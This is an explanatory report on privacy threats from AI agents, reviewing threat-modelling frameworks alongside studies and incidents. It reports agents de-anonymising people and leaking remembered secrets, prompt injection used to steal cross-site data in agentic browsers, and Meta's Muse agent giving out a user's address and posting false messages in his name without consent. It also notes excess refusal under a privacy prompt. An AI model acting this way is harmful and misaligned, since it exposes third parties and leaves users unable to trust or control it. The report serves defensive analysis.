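OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarizes a comparison by GitGuardian. GitGuardian found that in 2025, code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets on public GitHub pages at about twice the rate of changes by human developers. The assistants may not have caused the whole difference, since people who rely on them may be less experienced or work on newer projects. The comparison covers only company secrets such as keys and passwords.

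Experiments with planted personal details could give a rate for personal data, if researchers also recorded how far each detail travels. The steps multiply:

Pr(public leak) = Pr(read) × Pr(copied, if read) × Pr(published, if copied)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads an irrelevant file in 20% of tasks, copies something from it into a new file or screenshot in 5% of those, and publishes 1% of the copies. It would then leak something publicly in 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of tasks, or one in 10,000. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the irrelevant file in 20% of tasks, which is 2,000 times as often, so a count of public leaks would miss nearly all of these disclosures.

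### One arrow, several permissions

The tree's branch for excessive exposure describes PixelLeak exactly, but an analyst would probably not have predicted it from a diagram. The diagram would show an arrow from the coding agent to GitHub, labeled something like "code changes and comments". GitHub is an approved recipient, and the private repository is the right place for the company's code. However, the agent uses the developer's login, which can also create new repositories and make them public. When the agent does this, the data follows the same arrow to GitHub but the public can read it, so a list of approved websites would not have stopped the leak.

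*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. It notes that a single shell command can combine many steps, so a mistake in one command tends to have larger consequences than a mistake in one click. It also separates the point at which a failure becomes visible from the point at which someone made it possible. In PixelLeak, the failure became visible when the agent published the screenshots, but the developer had made it possible earlier by giving the agent a login that could publish.

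The arrow from the home folder in Ana's diagram has a similar problem. The analyst may label it "referral letter" because that is what the task needs, but the permission covers every file in the folder. The arrow to the model provider doesn't have this problem if it is labeled "the context". The copies left by settings files and error handlers usually have no arrow.

The configuration file incident and PixelLeak both began when agents could not do their task by the normal route. In the first, the agent could not find a file, and in PixelLeak, the agents could not attach an image. A data flow diagram shows the routes that exist, so it does not prompt an analyst to consider what happens when one is missing, and the data disclosure tree has no branch for this case either. The analyst would have to consider separately, for each task, what the agent could do with its permissions if the normal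 route failed.

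## Can an agent work out who someone is from scattered records?

In most of the leaks described so far, the agent passed on or acted on a fact that was already written down. An agent can also produce a fact that nobody wrote down, by combining individually harmless records. For example, it might work out who wrote an anonymous post, or that its user is seeing a counsellor. LINDDUN covers these harms in its linking and identifying categories, but it was designed for conventional software.

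### Joining two datasets

Suppose a US hospital publishes treatment records without names but with each patient's zip code, birth date and gender. A voter list has the same three details plus names. Anyone with both can match a treatment record to a voter (linking) and then read the name (identifying).

Zip code, birth date and gender each describe thousands of people, but together they usually narrow a country of over 300 million to one person. Suppose a female patient lives in a zip code with 10,000 residents, about 5,000 of them women. Their birth dates are spread over some 80 years, or about 29,000 days. The expected number of other women who share the patient's birth date is therefore about 5,000 / 29,000 = 0.17, and the chance that there are none is about 84%. The real figure is similar. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya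 Sweeney's finding that these three details could uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

An analyst can find this threat by reading the column headings. She can also see that publishing only the year of birth would be a remedy, since about 60 women in the zip code share each birth year.

### What an agent adds

The hospital example works because both datasets have the same columns, but most of what people write about themselves is ordinary text. Connecting an anonymous forum account to a name used to take a skilled investigator hours, so hardly anyone did it unless the target was important. An agent can do all of this itself by reading the posts, picking out details such as a job or home town, searching the web for people who match, and checking each candidate against the remaining details.

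Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

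People who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful about anonymity than most, so the 67% is likely too high for ordinary accounts, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, but that would make the agent's answers less reliable. For example, if it still named the wrong person for 7% of accounts but the right person for only 10%, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. This would also create a privacy problem for the people wrongly named.

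A second experiment shows that the most important step is having a language model reason about possible matches. Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles with several methods, each tuned so that 99% of its answers were correct. An adaptation of an older matching algorithm found 0.1% of the matches, and a search for similar profiles found 4.4%. When a language model also reasoned about the best candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%.

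### Identification as a by-product

Lermen and colleagues told their agents to identify people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tested whether agents do so when the user has asked for something else. They call the failure inference-driven linkage: an agent reconstructs a specific person's identity by combining cues that identify nobody individually with supporting evidence from elsewhere. In symbols:

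Π: (D_anon, D_aux) → (î, E)

D_anon is the anonymized material, D_aux is the other information the agent has or finds, î is the person it proposes, and E is its evidence. Π is the procedure that produces î and E from D_anon and D_aux, whether by comparing two tables or searching the web.

Two of the tests by Ko and colleagues repeat famous cases. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few known film ratings could pick out a person's record in an anonymous dataset from Netflix. Ko and colleagues drew three samples of 1,000 Netflix users. For each user, they took two to eight ratings, changed about half of them by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find the matching record among the 1,000. It could run code but not search the web.

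With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% or 60.2% for the 2008 algorithm, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, both models and the algorithm were right at least 97% of the time. So only GPT-5 clearly beat the older algorithm, and mainly when it had few ratings. But the algorithm needed experts to design and tune it, while the agents needed only general instructions in plain English.

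The other case uses search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any that contained the searcher's own name. A Gemini agent with web access identified 10 of the searchers, and the researchers confirmed each identification with public evidence. This links each person's name to all their released searches, including any about illness, debt or divorce. Ordinary histories would have fewer clues, so an agent might identify less than a quarter of the people behind them.

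### The InferLink benchmark

The third test, InferLink, is closest to what an office assistant does. Each case has two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person is in both. The tables share five attributes, three common and two distinctive, such as an unusual number of refunds or an entry to a restricted area at a certain time. The shared attributes are personal traits in 20 cases, times and places in another 20, and a mixture in the last 20.

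Ko and colleagues gave the agent each pair of tables with three different requests. In one case, the tables are a shop's purchase records and a set of anonymous reviews. The first request, an innocent one, is to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second is to find any customer who appears in both tables, and the third is to find a particular customer's reviews. They ran the resulting 180 combinations with three models.

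They then repeated the runs with a privacy prompt instructing the agent not to match people across the tables by shared attributes, to refuse requests to identify someone, and to offer overall statistics instead.

| Request | Model | Person identified | With privacy prompt | Task completed | With privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent task | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
| Innocent task | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
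| Innocent task | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73% | 63% |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
| Find a particular person | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| Find a particular person | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Find a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

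Claude's 77% on innocent tasks is the most worrying result, but the design of the tasks made matching people across tables likely. Ko and colleagues chose questions that nobody could answer from one table alone. For example, the obvious way to find out whether reviewers spend more is to match reviewers to customers, and a human analyst might do the same. GPT-5's 13% shows that a model can usually complete such a task without identifying anyone. The tables are also tiny, and matching would be harder among thousands of similar people.

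The models rarely refused when asked directly. GPT-5's highest refusal rate was 25%, when it had to find a particular person from times and places. Ko and colleagues suspect that combining a particular target with times and places looks more like surveillance.

The privacy prompt worked well, but it reduced the completion of innocent tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop was in Claude's completion rate, which fell from 99% to 45% when the user asked for a particular person. This seems overly cautious, because GPT-5 still completed 82% of the same tasks while hardly ever identifying anyone. However, the prompt described the test situation almost exactly, with one identified file and one anonymous file. An assistant that reads mail and web pages would first have to recognize that the material was anonymous.

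Suppose Ana asks her assistant which of two dermatologists is better. It reads the anonymous reviews on each clinic's page, and one reviewer of the second clinic says he had a mole removed the week before the city marathon. Ana's email contains a message from her colleague Ben, who is dropping out of the marathon because of "a small procedure". The assistant might connect the two and tell Ana that Ben was happy with the second clinic. Ana never asked who wrote the review, and Ben had posted it anonymously and hadn't told her about the mole.

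### Conversations with an AI as evidence

People also leave clues in conversations with AI systems. Ko and colleagues point out that these conversations can reveal more than a list of searches, because the assistant asks follow-up questions. Someone who mentions knee pain may then say when, where and during which sport the injury happened.

Anthropic published interviews in which 125 scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI, after removing names and other direct identifiers. Ko and colleagues' agent identified six of them, mainly by matching the scientists' research methods to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two incorrectly, though they could not be certain of the matches.

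Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. Despite the masking, the agent identified one person by narrowing down the place, employer, research topic and role, then comparing dates in the conversations with public career histories. The conversations came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 people, so they could check the answer. One success is too few to estimate how often this would happen.

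### Facts that accumulate in memory

An assistant with memory collects such details in normal use. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's authorization. Ding and colleagues also find that researchers measure leaks from memory much more often than they build systems that keep a fact within the setting it came from.

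Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured how well models decide by themselves which personal facts to share. They invented ten people with an average of 147 recorded facts each, about subjects such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. The model received all of a person's facts and had to write a message for a purpose such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease. There were 49 such purposes, about 46 of which applied to each person. On average, a message needed about seven of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate to share.

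Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label which facts were appropriate by answering as three kinds of people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept a label only if all three agreed, so the benchmark covers fairly clear violations. For example, a message to a landlord mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing licence, and a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus.

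The benchmark measures completeness, the share of necessary facts that the model includes, and violations, the share of facts that it reveals inappropriately at least once across all the situations, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 44%. GPT-5 scored 25.1% for violations and 56.6% for completeness, Claude 4 Sonnet 44.4% and 59.1%, and Qwen-3 32B 69.1% and 57.6%. Stricter prompts reduced GPT-5's violations only by making it leave out necessary facts too.

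A violation score of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of messages contained a leak, because one slip in a couple of hundred messages is enough for a fact to count. This is still a sensible measure for memory, since an assistant has many opportunities to reveal the same fact. If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in any one message, the probability that it appears in at least one of *n* messages is

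1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

if the messages are independent. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 40, this is 33%. In the experiment, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A test of single tasks would therefore make an assistant look much safer than it is over a year of use.

The models often identified the relevant subject but not which details were needed. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, along with 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Adding inappropriate facts to memory also increased violations, even though the necessary facts stayed the same.

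The test has some weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote the labels and was also one of the models tested, so the labels may have favoured it. The automated judge counted only facts stated in full, so it missed hints. The models wrote single messages without tools, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Later training can also change a model's behaviour. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses the same benchmark and reports that models became worse at separating necessary from inappropriate memories after further training on harmless data.

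### Secrets that no single session contains

In CIMemories, each sensitive fact is stored in memory as a complete statement. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that are revealed only when separate records are combined. In its example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code she used to book it in another. A later session includes a public directory, which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three records show that she is going to counselling at that clinic on that date. If she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling, though the list doesn't require it.

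Yang and colleagues' benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases, each spread over four or five sessions. Three AI validators confirmed that no single session revealed the secret. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a leak only if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

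The model revealed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with the six memory systems, and in 22.9% when it received the complete conversations instead. The lower rates are partly due to forgetting. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, supplied the model with all three details in only 60% of trials.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the names and codes linking the records with labels unique to each record. In 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still visible, leaks fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system, from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the complete history. The secret thus depends heavily on the connections between records, and a filter that looks for sensitive values one at a time could miss it.

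These results come from seven small models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found leaks with every one. None is close in capability to the best current models, which should be better at connecting the clues but may also be better at not disclosing them.

### Does LINDDUN already cover inference?

There is a good case that LINDDUN already covers this threat. Liao and colleagues define identifying as learning someone's identity "through leaks, deduction, or inference", which describes Ko and colleagues' experiments. Liao and colleagues also left the linking and identifying categories unchanged when they extended LINDDUN to generative AI.

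LINDDUN's linking tree also has a node for profiling an individual. The US standards agency NIST applies it in an example where a clerk hands a biological sample to a laboratory technician. The sample isn't labeled with a diagnosis, but people who know that the technician works on a particular disease can infer from the delivery that the sample is linked to that disease.

Bellemans and colleagues, however, describe detailed profiles built from seemingly harmless inputs as a new risk of generative AI. These positions are compatible if the harm is old but arises in a new way. In that case, LINDDUN has the right category, but an analyst may still miss the threat.

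In NIST's example, the analyst could see both facts, the delivery and the technician's speciality. With session identifiers or browser fingerprints, she can at least point to a value that appears in two places. The trees work well in such cases because they direct her to linkable data in a flow or a store. In Ben's case, the review and the email share no name, number or code. The assistant can connect them because it understands that "a small procedure" before a marathon could be the removal of a mole. This happens inside the process, which the diagram shows only as a circle.

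An analyst could still predict Ben's case by comparing the assistant's sources two at a time. Ana's assistant has five private sources, which make ten pairs, and the open web adds five more pairs. For each pair, the analyst could ask whether the same person might appear in both sources, named in one and anonymous in the other. This could produce a threat such as "The assistant may recognise the author of an anonymous review from Ana's email and name him", which is specific enough for a developer to test. PRO doesn't include this comparison, but it would take only an hour or two.

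Memory is much harder to check this way. The cases in MemJoin combine at least four sessions, and 100 sessions contain about 3.9 million possible sets of four. The analyst also works before any of these sessions take place. Her diagram has an arrow labeled "notes from earlier sessions", so she can reasonably record that the notes may combine to reveal something about Ana, but she cannot know that the combination will be a date, a booking code and a directory page. To find leaks like that, someone has to plant the pieces in a working assistant's memory and give it ordinary tasks, as Yang and colleagues did.

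## Who causes a leak, who knows of it and who answers for it?

In Yang and colleagues' tests, models mentioned a user's counselling when answering an ordinary request, although nobody had attacked them or asked about the counselling. Other leaks involve someone who wants the data, such as the company that runs the agent, the website that receives its clicks, or a criminal. The same fact may leak in each case, but different people could have prevented it, and some of those affected may never find out.

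### Four causes

Ana's assistant could reveal her brother's diagnosis for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What happens | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own misjudgement | The assistant types the diagnosis into the booking form because it seems relevant | The assistant's developer |
| A provider or deployer that collects too much | The developer's log keeps the brother's whole email for years | The company that keeps the log |
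| A curious recipient | The clinic infers the family history from the guide the assistant opens | The clinic, or the developer |
| An attacker using prompt injection | Text planted on a web page gets the assistant to send the email to a stranger | The developer, by limiting what the assistant can read and send |

A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to use, such as a clinic with an agent at its reception desk.

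LINDDUN classifies threats by what happens to the person, so most of these leaks would appear under data disclosure whatever their cause. But an analyst needs to know the cause to judge how likely a leak is. A developer can measure misjudgement by giving the agent ordinary tasks and counting the leaks. Over-collection needs no such test, because the software is designed to do it every time. A curious recipient doesn't need to do anything unusual either. Older methods of spying across websites relied on technical side effects in the browser, such as how quickly it loads a stored page. Shahriar and colleagues point out that in AgentTell the agent's own choices revealed the secret, with no hostile content and with the browser's protections intact.

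Prompt injection differs because someone is trying to make it succeed. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one text, and sometimes follows instructions planted in that material. Tests on ordinary pages can't measure this risk, since those pages contain no planted instructions. A low success rate isn't very reassuring, because an injection that works on 1% of the 100,000 agents that read a page still gives the attacker 1,000 victims, and the attacker can rewrite the text to try for more.

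An injection is most dangerous when an agent reads text that outsiders could have written, has access to private data, and can act without approval. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns against combining all three, a principle it calls the "Rule of 2". Its example is an agent that answers email automatically. Ana's assistant also breaks the rule, because it reads strangers' web pages, has access to her patient portal, and fills in forms by itself.

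The causes can also make each other worse. An attacker can take only what the agent can reach, so a provider that keeps ten years of notes instead of one month increases the damage from any successful injection.

### The separation between websites

The same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading both. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They found that in the least restrictive ones, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. A malicious page that gets the agent to follow its instructions can obtain data from another site or have the agent act there in the user's name.

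The two researchers, both at the University of Washington, demonstrated such a theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so a similar attack could work on them if an injection succeeded. A news item from the university lists all four browsers as creating ways around the policy. That fairly describes their design, but the researchers completed the attack only on Atlas. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents more limited abilities and had better security.

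The vendors disagreed on whether this was their problem. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated one on Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a passive violation, and they call a violation caused by an injection "proactive". Suppose a page displays content from another site, and the user asks the agent to summarize the page and enter the summary in a text box on the same page. The agent may include the other site's content, which the page's owner could not otherwise read. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five browsers and six models, mostly on invented pages, and found violations of both kinds. Their tests without an attacker covered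 nine combinations of source and destination, compared with 50 in the main attack tests.

However, an agent that carries data between sites may be doing what the user wants. Ana would be annoyed if her assistant couldn't copy a referral number from her patient portal to the clinic's form. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore count only transfers the user hasn't authorized, but web addresses alone don't show which transfers those are. Comparing addresses would also miss a leak within one site, such as when an agent copies a private message on a health forum into a public post there.

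### The Muse incident

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put Meta's new agent Muse in charge of selling his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He did it as an experiment, according to the Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived that night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there.

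*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline from a message that Muse sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times. Muse sent the false reply at 9:27. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account.

Meta hasn't accepted all of this. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in similar reports his team had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton was describing earlier cases and had only just contacted Robb about this one, so his remark doesn't count for much against Robb's account. The timeline may also be wrong, because it comes from Muse, and agents can misreport what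 they have done, as AgentTell's false assurances showed. The session logs would be better evidence than either.

The buyer asked for the address, as any buyer would, and nothing in these accounts suggests an attack. If Robb is right, the cause was either misjudgement or poor design. Meta says Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, so either the check failed or Muse didn't treat giving out a home address as sensitive.

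In the terms of contextual integrity, the disclosure violated the transmission principle. A seller normally gives out the address after accepting the offer and choosing a time when he will be at home, and Robb had done neither. An analyst who checked only whether each item was necessary could have approved this flow, because the buyer needed the address to collect the keyboard and was the right person to receive it.

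Unawareness affected both men. Robb learned of the sale too late to stop it, and the buyer presumably thought Robb himself was answering. The buyer's unawareness is easy to miss because he was not Muse's user, but it led him to make a wasted trip.

### Words he never wrote

Robb's account now holds a deal, a claim that he is at home and an apology, none of which he wrote. LINDDUN's closest threat type is non-repudiation, but it assumes that the person did what the record shows. In the earlier example of the woman who searched for abortion clinics, the record harms her because it stops her from denying something true. Robb would be telling the truth if he denied writing these things, but the record would contradict him.

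The two harms also need opposite remedies. Someone worried about non-repudiation wants fewer records, or records that expire, while Robb needs an additional record showing that Muse wrote the message. But a log that proved this would probably also preserve his instructions to Muse, which creates an ordinary non-repudiation threat.

Other categories fit only in part. STRIDE includes spoofing, or posing as someone else, but an analyst checking for it would normally look for an intruder, and Robb had given Muse permission to use his account. LINDDUN4GenAI has a characteristic for personal data that a model invents. This covers "Yep, I'm here!", which is a false statement about Robb, but not the deal, which is a commitment attributed to Robb that he never made. AEPD recommends a different threat modeling framework, LIINE4DU, whose ten categories include inaccuracy and deception. Inaccuracy would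 fit the false statement and deception might fit what happened to the buyer, but neither clearly fits the deal.

The harm can be much greater than a bad rating. Suppose Ana's assistant fills in her life insurance application and answers "no" to a question about cancer in the family, because this time it didn't open her brother's email. No private fact has leaked, but the insurer now has a false statement in Ana's name and may refuse to pay if her family makes a claim.

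Agents also make true records less reliable as evidence. If an agent writes 30% of the messages from a user's account, then without other evidence, there is a 70% chance that the user wrote a given message. A user who did send a threat could blame the agent, and without a log she would look the same as someone in Robb's position.

Websites also struggle to tell who is acting. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. If something goes wrong, however, a human assistant who sent a message from her employer's account could confirm that she wrote it, whereas a user whose agent sent the message depends on logs that the agent's developer may control.

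### What users know about their agents

Robb didn't know what his agent had done. Users may also not know what an agent collects. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in interviews what they thought agents that operate a screen collected, sent, stored and shared. All of them knew at least one such product, and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Many users still had no clear idea what happened to their data. One said the companies had not specifically disclosed what they pass to third parties. Others guessed that the agents uploaded their data to cloud servers or used it for training, but had no evidence either way. They worried mostly about screenshots, which someone might reuse for another purpose. Some distrusted the products because of news stories or the company's reputation.

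Zhang and colleagues say some participants mistakenly believed that agents could collect company files from their laptops. That belief may be wrong about an agent confined to a web page, but an agent with access to the home folder can collect those files. Permissions differ between products, so even a well-informed user could easily be wrong about what a particular agent can collect.

All 15 participants were Chinese, 14 were men, and the researchers recruited them through social media, so the interviews can show what kinds of misunderstanding exist but not how common they are. People with less technical experience would probably know even less. The interviews led to PrivWeb, a browser add-on that points out sensitive data before an agent uses it. The 14 people who tried it felt that their privacy was at less risk, but this doesn't show that they understood the risk better.

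How much a user sees also depends on how often the product asks for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive operations, whereas Comet continued on its own once started.

Even a user who discovers a problem may not be able to undo it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all its past transactions in less than a second. The user can withdraw access later but cannot take back the data the agent has already seen. Similarly, users of OpenAI's "dots", a set of always-on agents, can turn off memory sharing between the dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what an agent has already received.

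According to Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), a user can tell Muse to forget something, but the message in which she first mentioned it may remain in the chat. Muse's instructions direct it not to tell her so. This fits LINDDUN's category of unawareness and unintervenability well, since the user may not know that she has less control than the word "forget" suggests. In Meta's favour, Time found the instructions in files that any Muse user can open, though probably few do.

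### People who never agreed

Users at least chose to use an agent, but the people who write to them didn't. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, whether or not they use Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Meta didn't dispute these findings. A spokesperson told Time that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share".

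But the user makes the choice, even though the information is about somebody else. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, says that people who don't use Muse can't opt out. When Ana's brother emailed her about his skin cancer, he was telling her in confidence. She can't consent on his behalf to a company's software reading the email and storing information from it under his name.

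People have always kept address books and letters, and remembered who was quarrelling with whom. Email companies already store messages from people who never signed up with them. Muse also draws inferences, and it collects on one page the details of a quarrel that a mail server would normally leave scattered over many messages. That page is stored on a computer that Meta runs. Meta has said that it will offer encryption that keeps out even its own staff, but this option did not yet exist in October 2026.

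Objecting is hard because many agents may keep pages on the same person. Time puts the number of Muse users at 4 million. If each user's agent kept pages on 50 people, an invented figure, there would be 200 million pages, many of them about the same people. Meta says that one user's data does not go to other users' agents. This limits how far the data can be linked, but it also leaves many separate files on each person. If Ben wanted his colleagues' agents to forget him, he would have to find out which colleagues used Muse and ask each of them to tell their agent to forget him.

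LINDDUN's "unawareness and unintervenability" category covers people mentioned in the user's files, but an analyst could still overlook them because, like Ana's brother, they are not in the diagram. Adding them as an outside party, even with no arrows attached, would remind the analyst to ask what they know about the use of their data and what they can do about it.

### Who is responsible in law?

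The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, assigns responsibility through two roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose a dermatology clinic uses an agent to manage its bookings. The clinic is the controller, and the company that supplies the agent is usually a processor. If that company uses another firm's model, the model provider is a sub-processor.

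AEPD holds the controller, here the clinic, responsible whether it runs the agent itself or buys the whole service from another company. If the clinic runs the agent, it can configure which outside services the agent uses. It must read their terms, establish a lawful basis for sending them data, and consider whether using them is proportionate. If it buys the service, it has the same duties and must also monitor the chain of sub-processors. When an agent adds recipients that the original processing did not have, the clinic must tell the people whose data it handles, including its own staff if their data is sent there.

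The guidance divides threats into those from authorized processing, which the organisation permits, and those from unauthorized processing. The authorized group has 15 headings, including excessive retention, memory that mixes different people's cases, and a lack of control over the agent's reasoning. The unauthorized group has three: prompt injection, illicit access to the agent's memory, and failures of external services. The number of headings doesn't measure risk, but the size of the authorized group is a useful reminder that an agent can resist attackers and still threaten privacy.

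Misjudgement and over-collection clearly belong in the authorized group, and prompt injection belongs in the other. A curious recipient fits neither very well. When an agent opens the skin cancer guide, the click is part of processing that the agent's deployer permitted, but the clinic that draws a conclusion from the click is a separate controller and has to justify that use itself.

One heading in the authorized group is shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor. This is relevant to any defence that an agent was only following instructions. A company that designs an agent to act while its user is asleep can't reasonably expect that user to catch every mistake.

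The guidance is much less help to Ana or Robb because it expressly excludes agents in the domestic sphere, though it notes that legal duties may arise there too. Robb also lives in Canada, where different law applies. The GDPR similarly exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so Ana would probably not be answerable to her brother under it for letting the assistant read his email. The exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for such activities, so the assistant's developer still has duties.

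The developer's role is less clear. A processor acts for a controller, and Ana, who is exempt, is not a controller in the usual sense. The developer looks much more like a controller if it decides what the assistant remembers or uses the sessions to improve its product. In the case of Muse, Meta would be a strong candidate for controller if European law applied, because it wrote the instructions for the hourly pages and uses de-identified lessons from users' agents to improve the product.

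Three months after the Spanish guidance, a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026). The draft of 12 May applies Convention 108+, an international treaty, to systems built on language models, including agents, and is meant for providers, deployers, public authorities and users. Under the convention, controllers and, where applicable, processors must examine the likely effects on people's rights before they begin processing data. The draft adds that this assessment cannot by itself justify the processing, and that some uses should not go ahead even with safeguards.

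The draft lists identifying who is accountable as a persistent problem, because several companies may each supply one layer of a system. It also warns that people may be unable to exercise their rights when they have no accessible record of what happened to their data. To complain about the assistant, Ana's brother would first have to learn that it had read his email, and then work out whether the developer, the model provider or the clinic had done something wrong.

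## How should the threat categories change for agents?

LINDDUN's seven threat types cover nearly every leak described so far, but it is often unclear which type applies. A click that reveals a secret could count as detecting, linking or data disclosure, and the deal that Muse made in Matt Robb's name doesn't clearly fit any type. LINDDUN4GenAI adds detail under the existing types. Other frameworks start instead from the layers of an agent, the attacks on it, or the social norms that its data flows should respect.

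### The nine new characteristics

LINDDUN4GenAI adds two threat characteristics under data disclosure, five under unawareness and unintervenability, and two under non-compliance.

"Data type structure", under data disclosure, concerns data that looks unreadable but that someone can convert back into readable form. For example, a language model can represent a passage of text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Liao and colleagues cite research that recovered the original text from embeddings. Ana's assistant might store its notes as embeddings so that it can search them by meaning, but a developer would be wrong to think this made the notes anonymous. The other addition to this category is "fabrication", where a model invents personal data and presents it as accurate.

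Four of the additions under unawareness and unintervenability concern people's ability to see their data and to correct or erase it. LINDDUN already had a node for access and another for correction and erasure. Each now has one branch for training data and one for data that a model has invented. Bellemans and colleagues explain that the usual remedies fail because developers generally can't remove one person's data from a trained model, and an invented claim has no record that anyone could correct or delete.

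The fifth category, "interference with personal decision making", covers manipulation, such as a chatbot telling people what they want to hear or encouraging them to harm themselves. Liao and colleagues also imagine a personnel chatbot that tells an employee his holiday is approved and later denies having said so. This category extends LINDDUN well beyond concerns about what others know about a person.

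The two additions to non-compliance cover breaches of the EU's AI Act and departures from AI standards and good practice. They remind an analyst to check those documents, but they don't describe anything specific that could go wrong.

Most of the nine characteristics concern what a model contains or what a chatbot says. Some also apply to agents; for example, fabrication covers Muse's false "Yep, I'm here!". But none describes an agent choosing an action, such as opening a file, clicking a filter or creating a public repository. Liao and colleagues discuss the unpredictability of generative AI and mention that a system could misread its context and share one person's data with another, but they didn't add a characteristic for this.

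The framework covers agents' behaviour mainly through examples. The knowledge base now has 100 examples for AI systems, including the 36 about agents. Each has a tag such as "chatbot" or "agentic", so a team can generate threat trees with only the material relevant to its system. A good example may well help an analyst find a similar threat, but PRO requires her only to decide whether each node applies.

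### Frameworks that start with attacks

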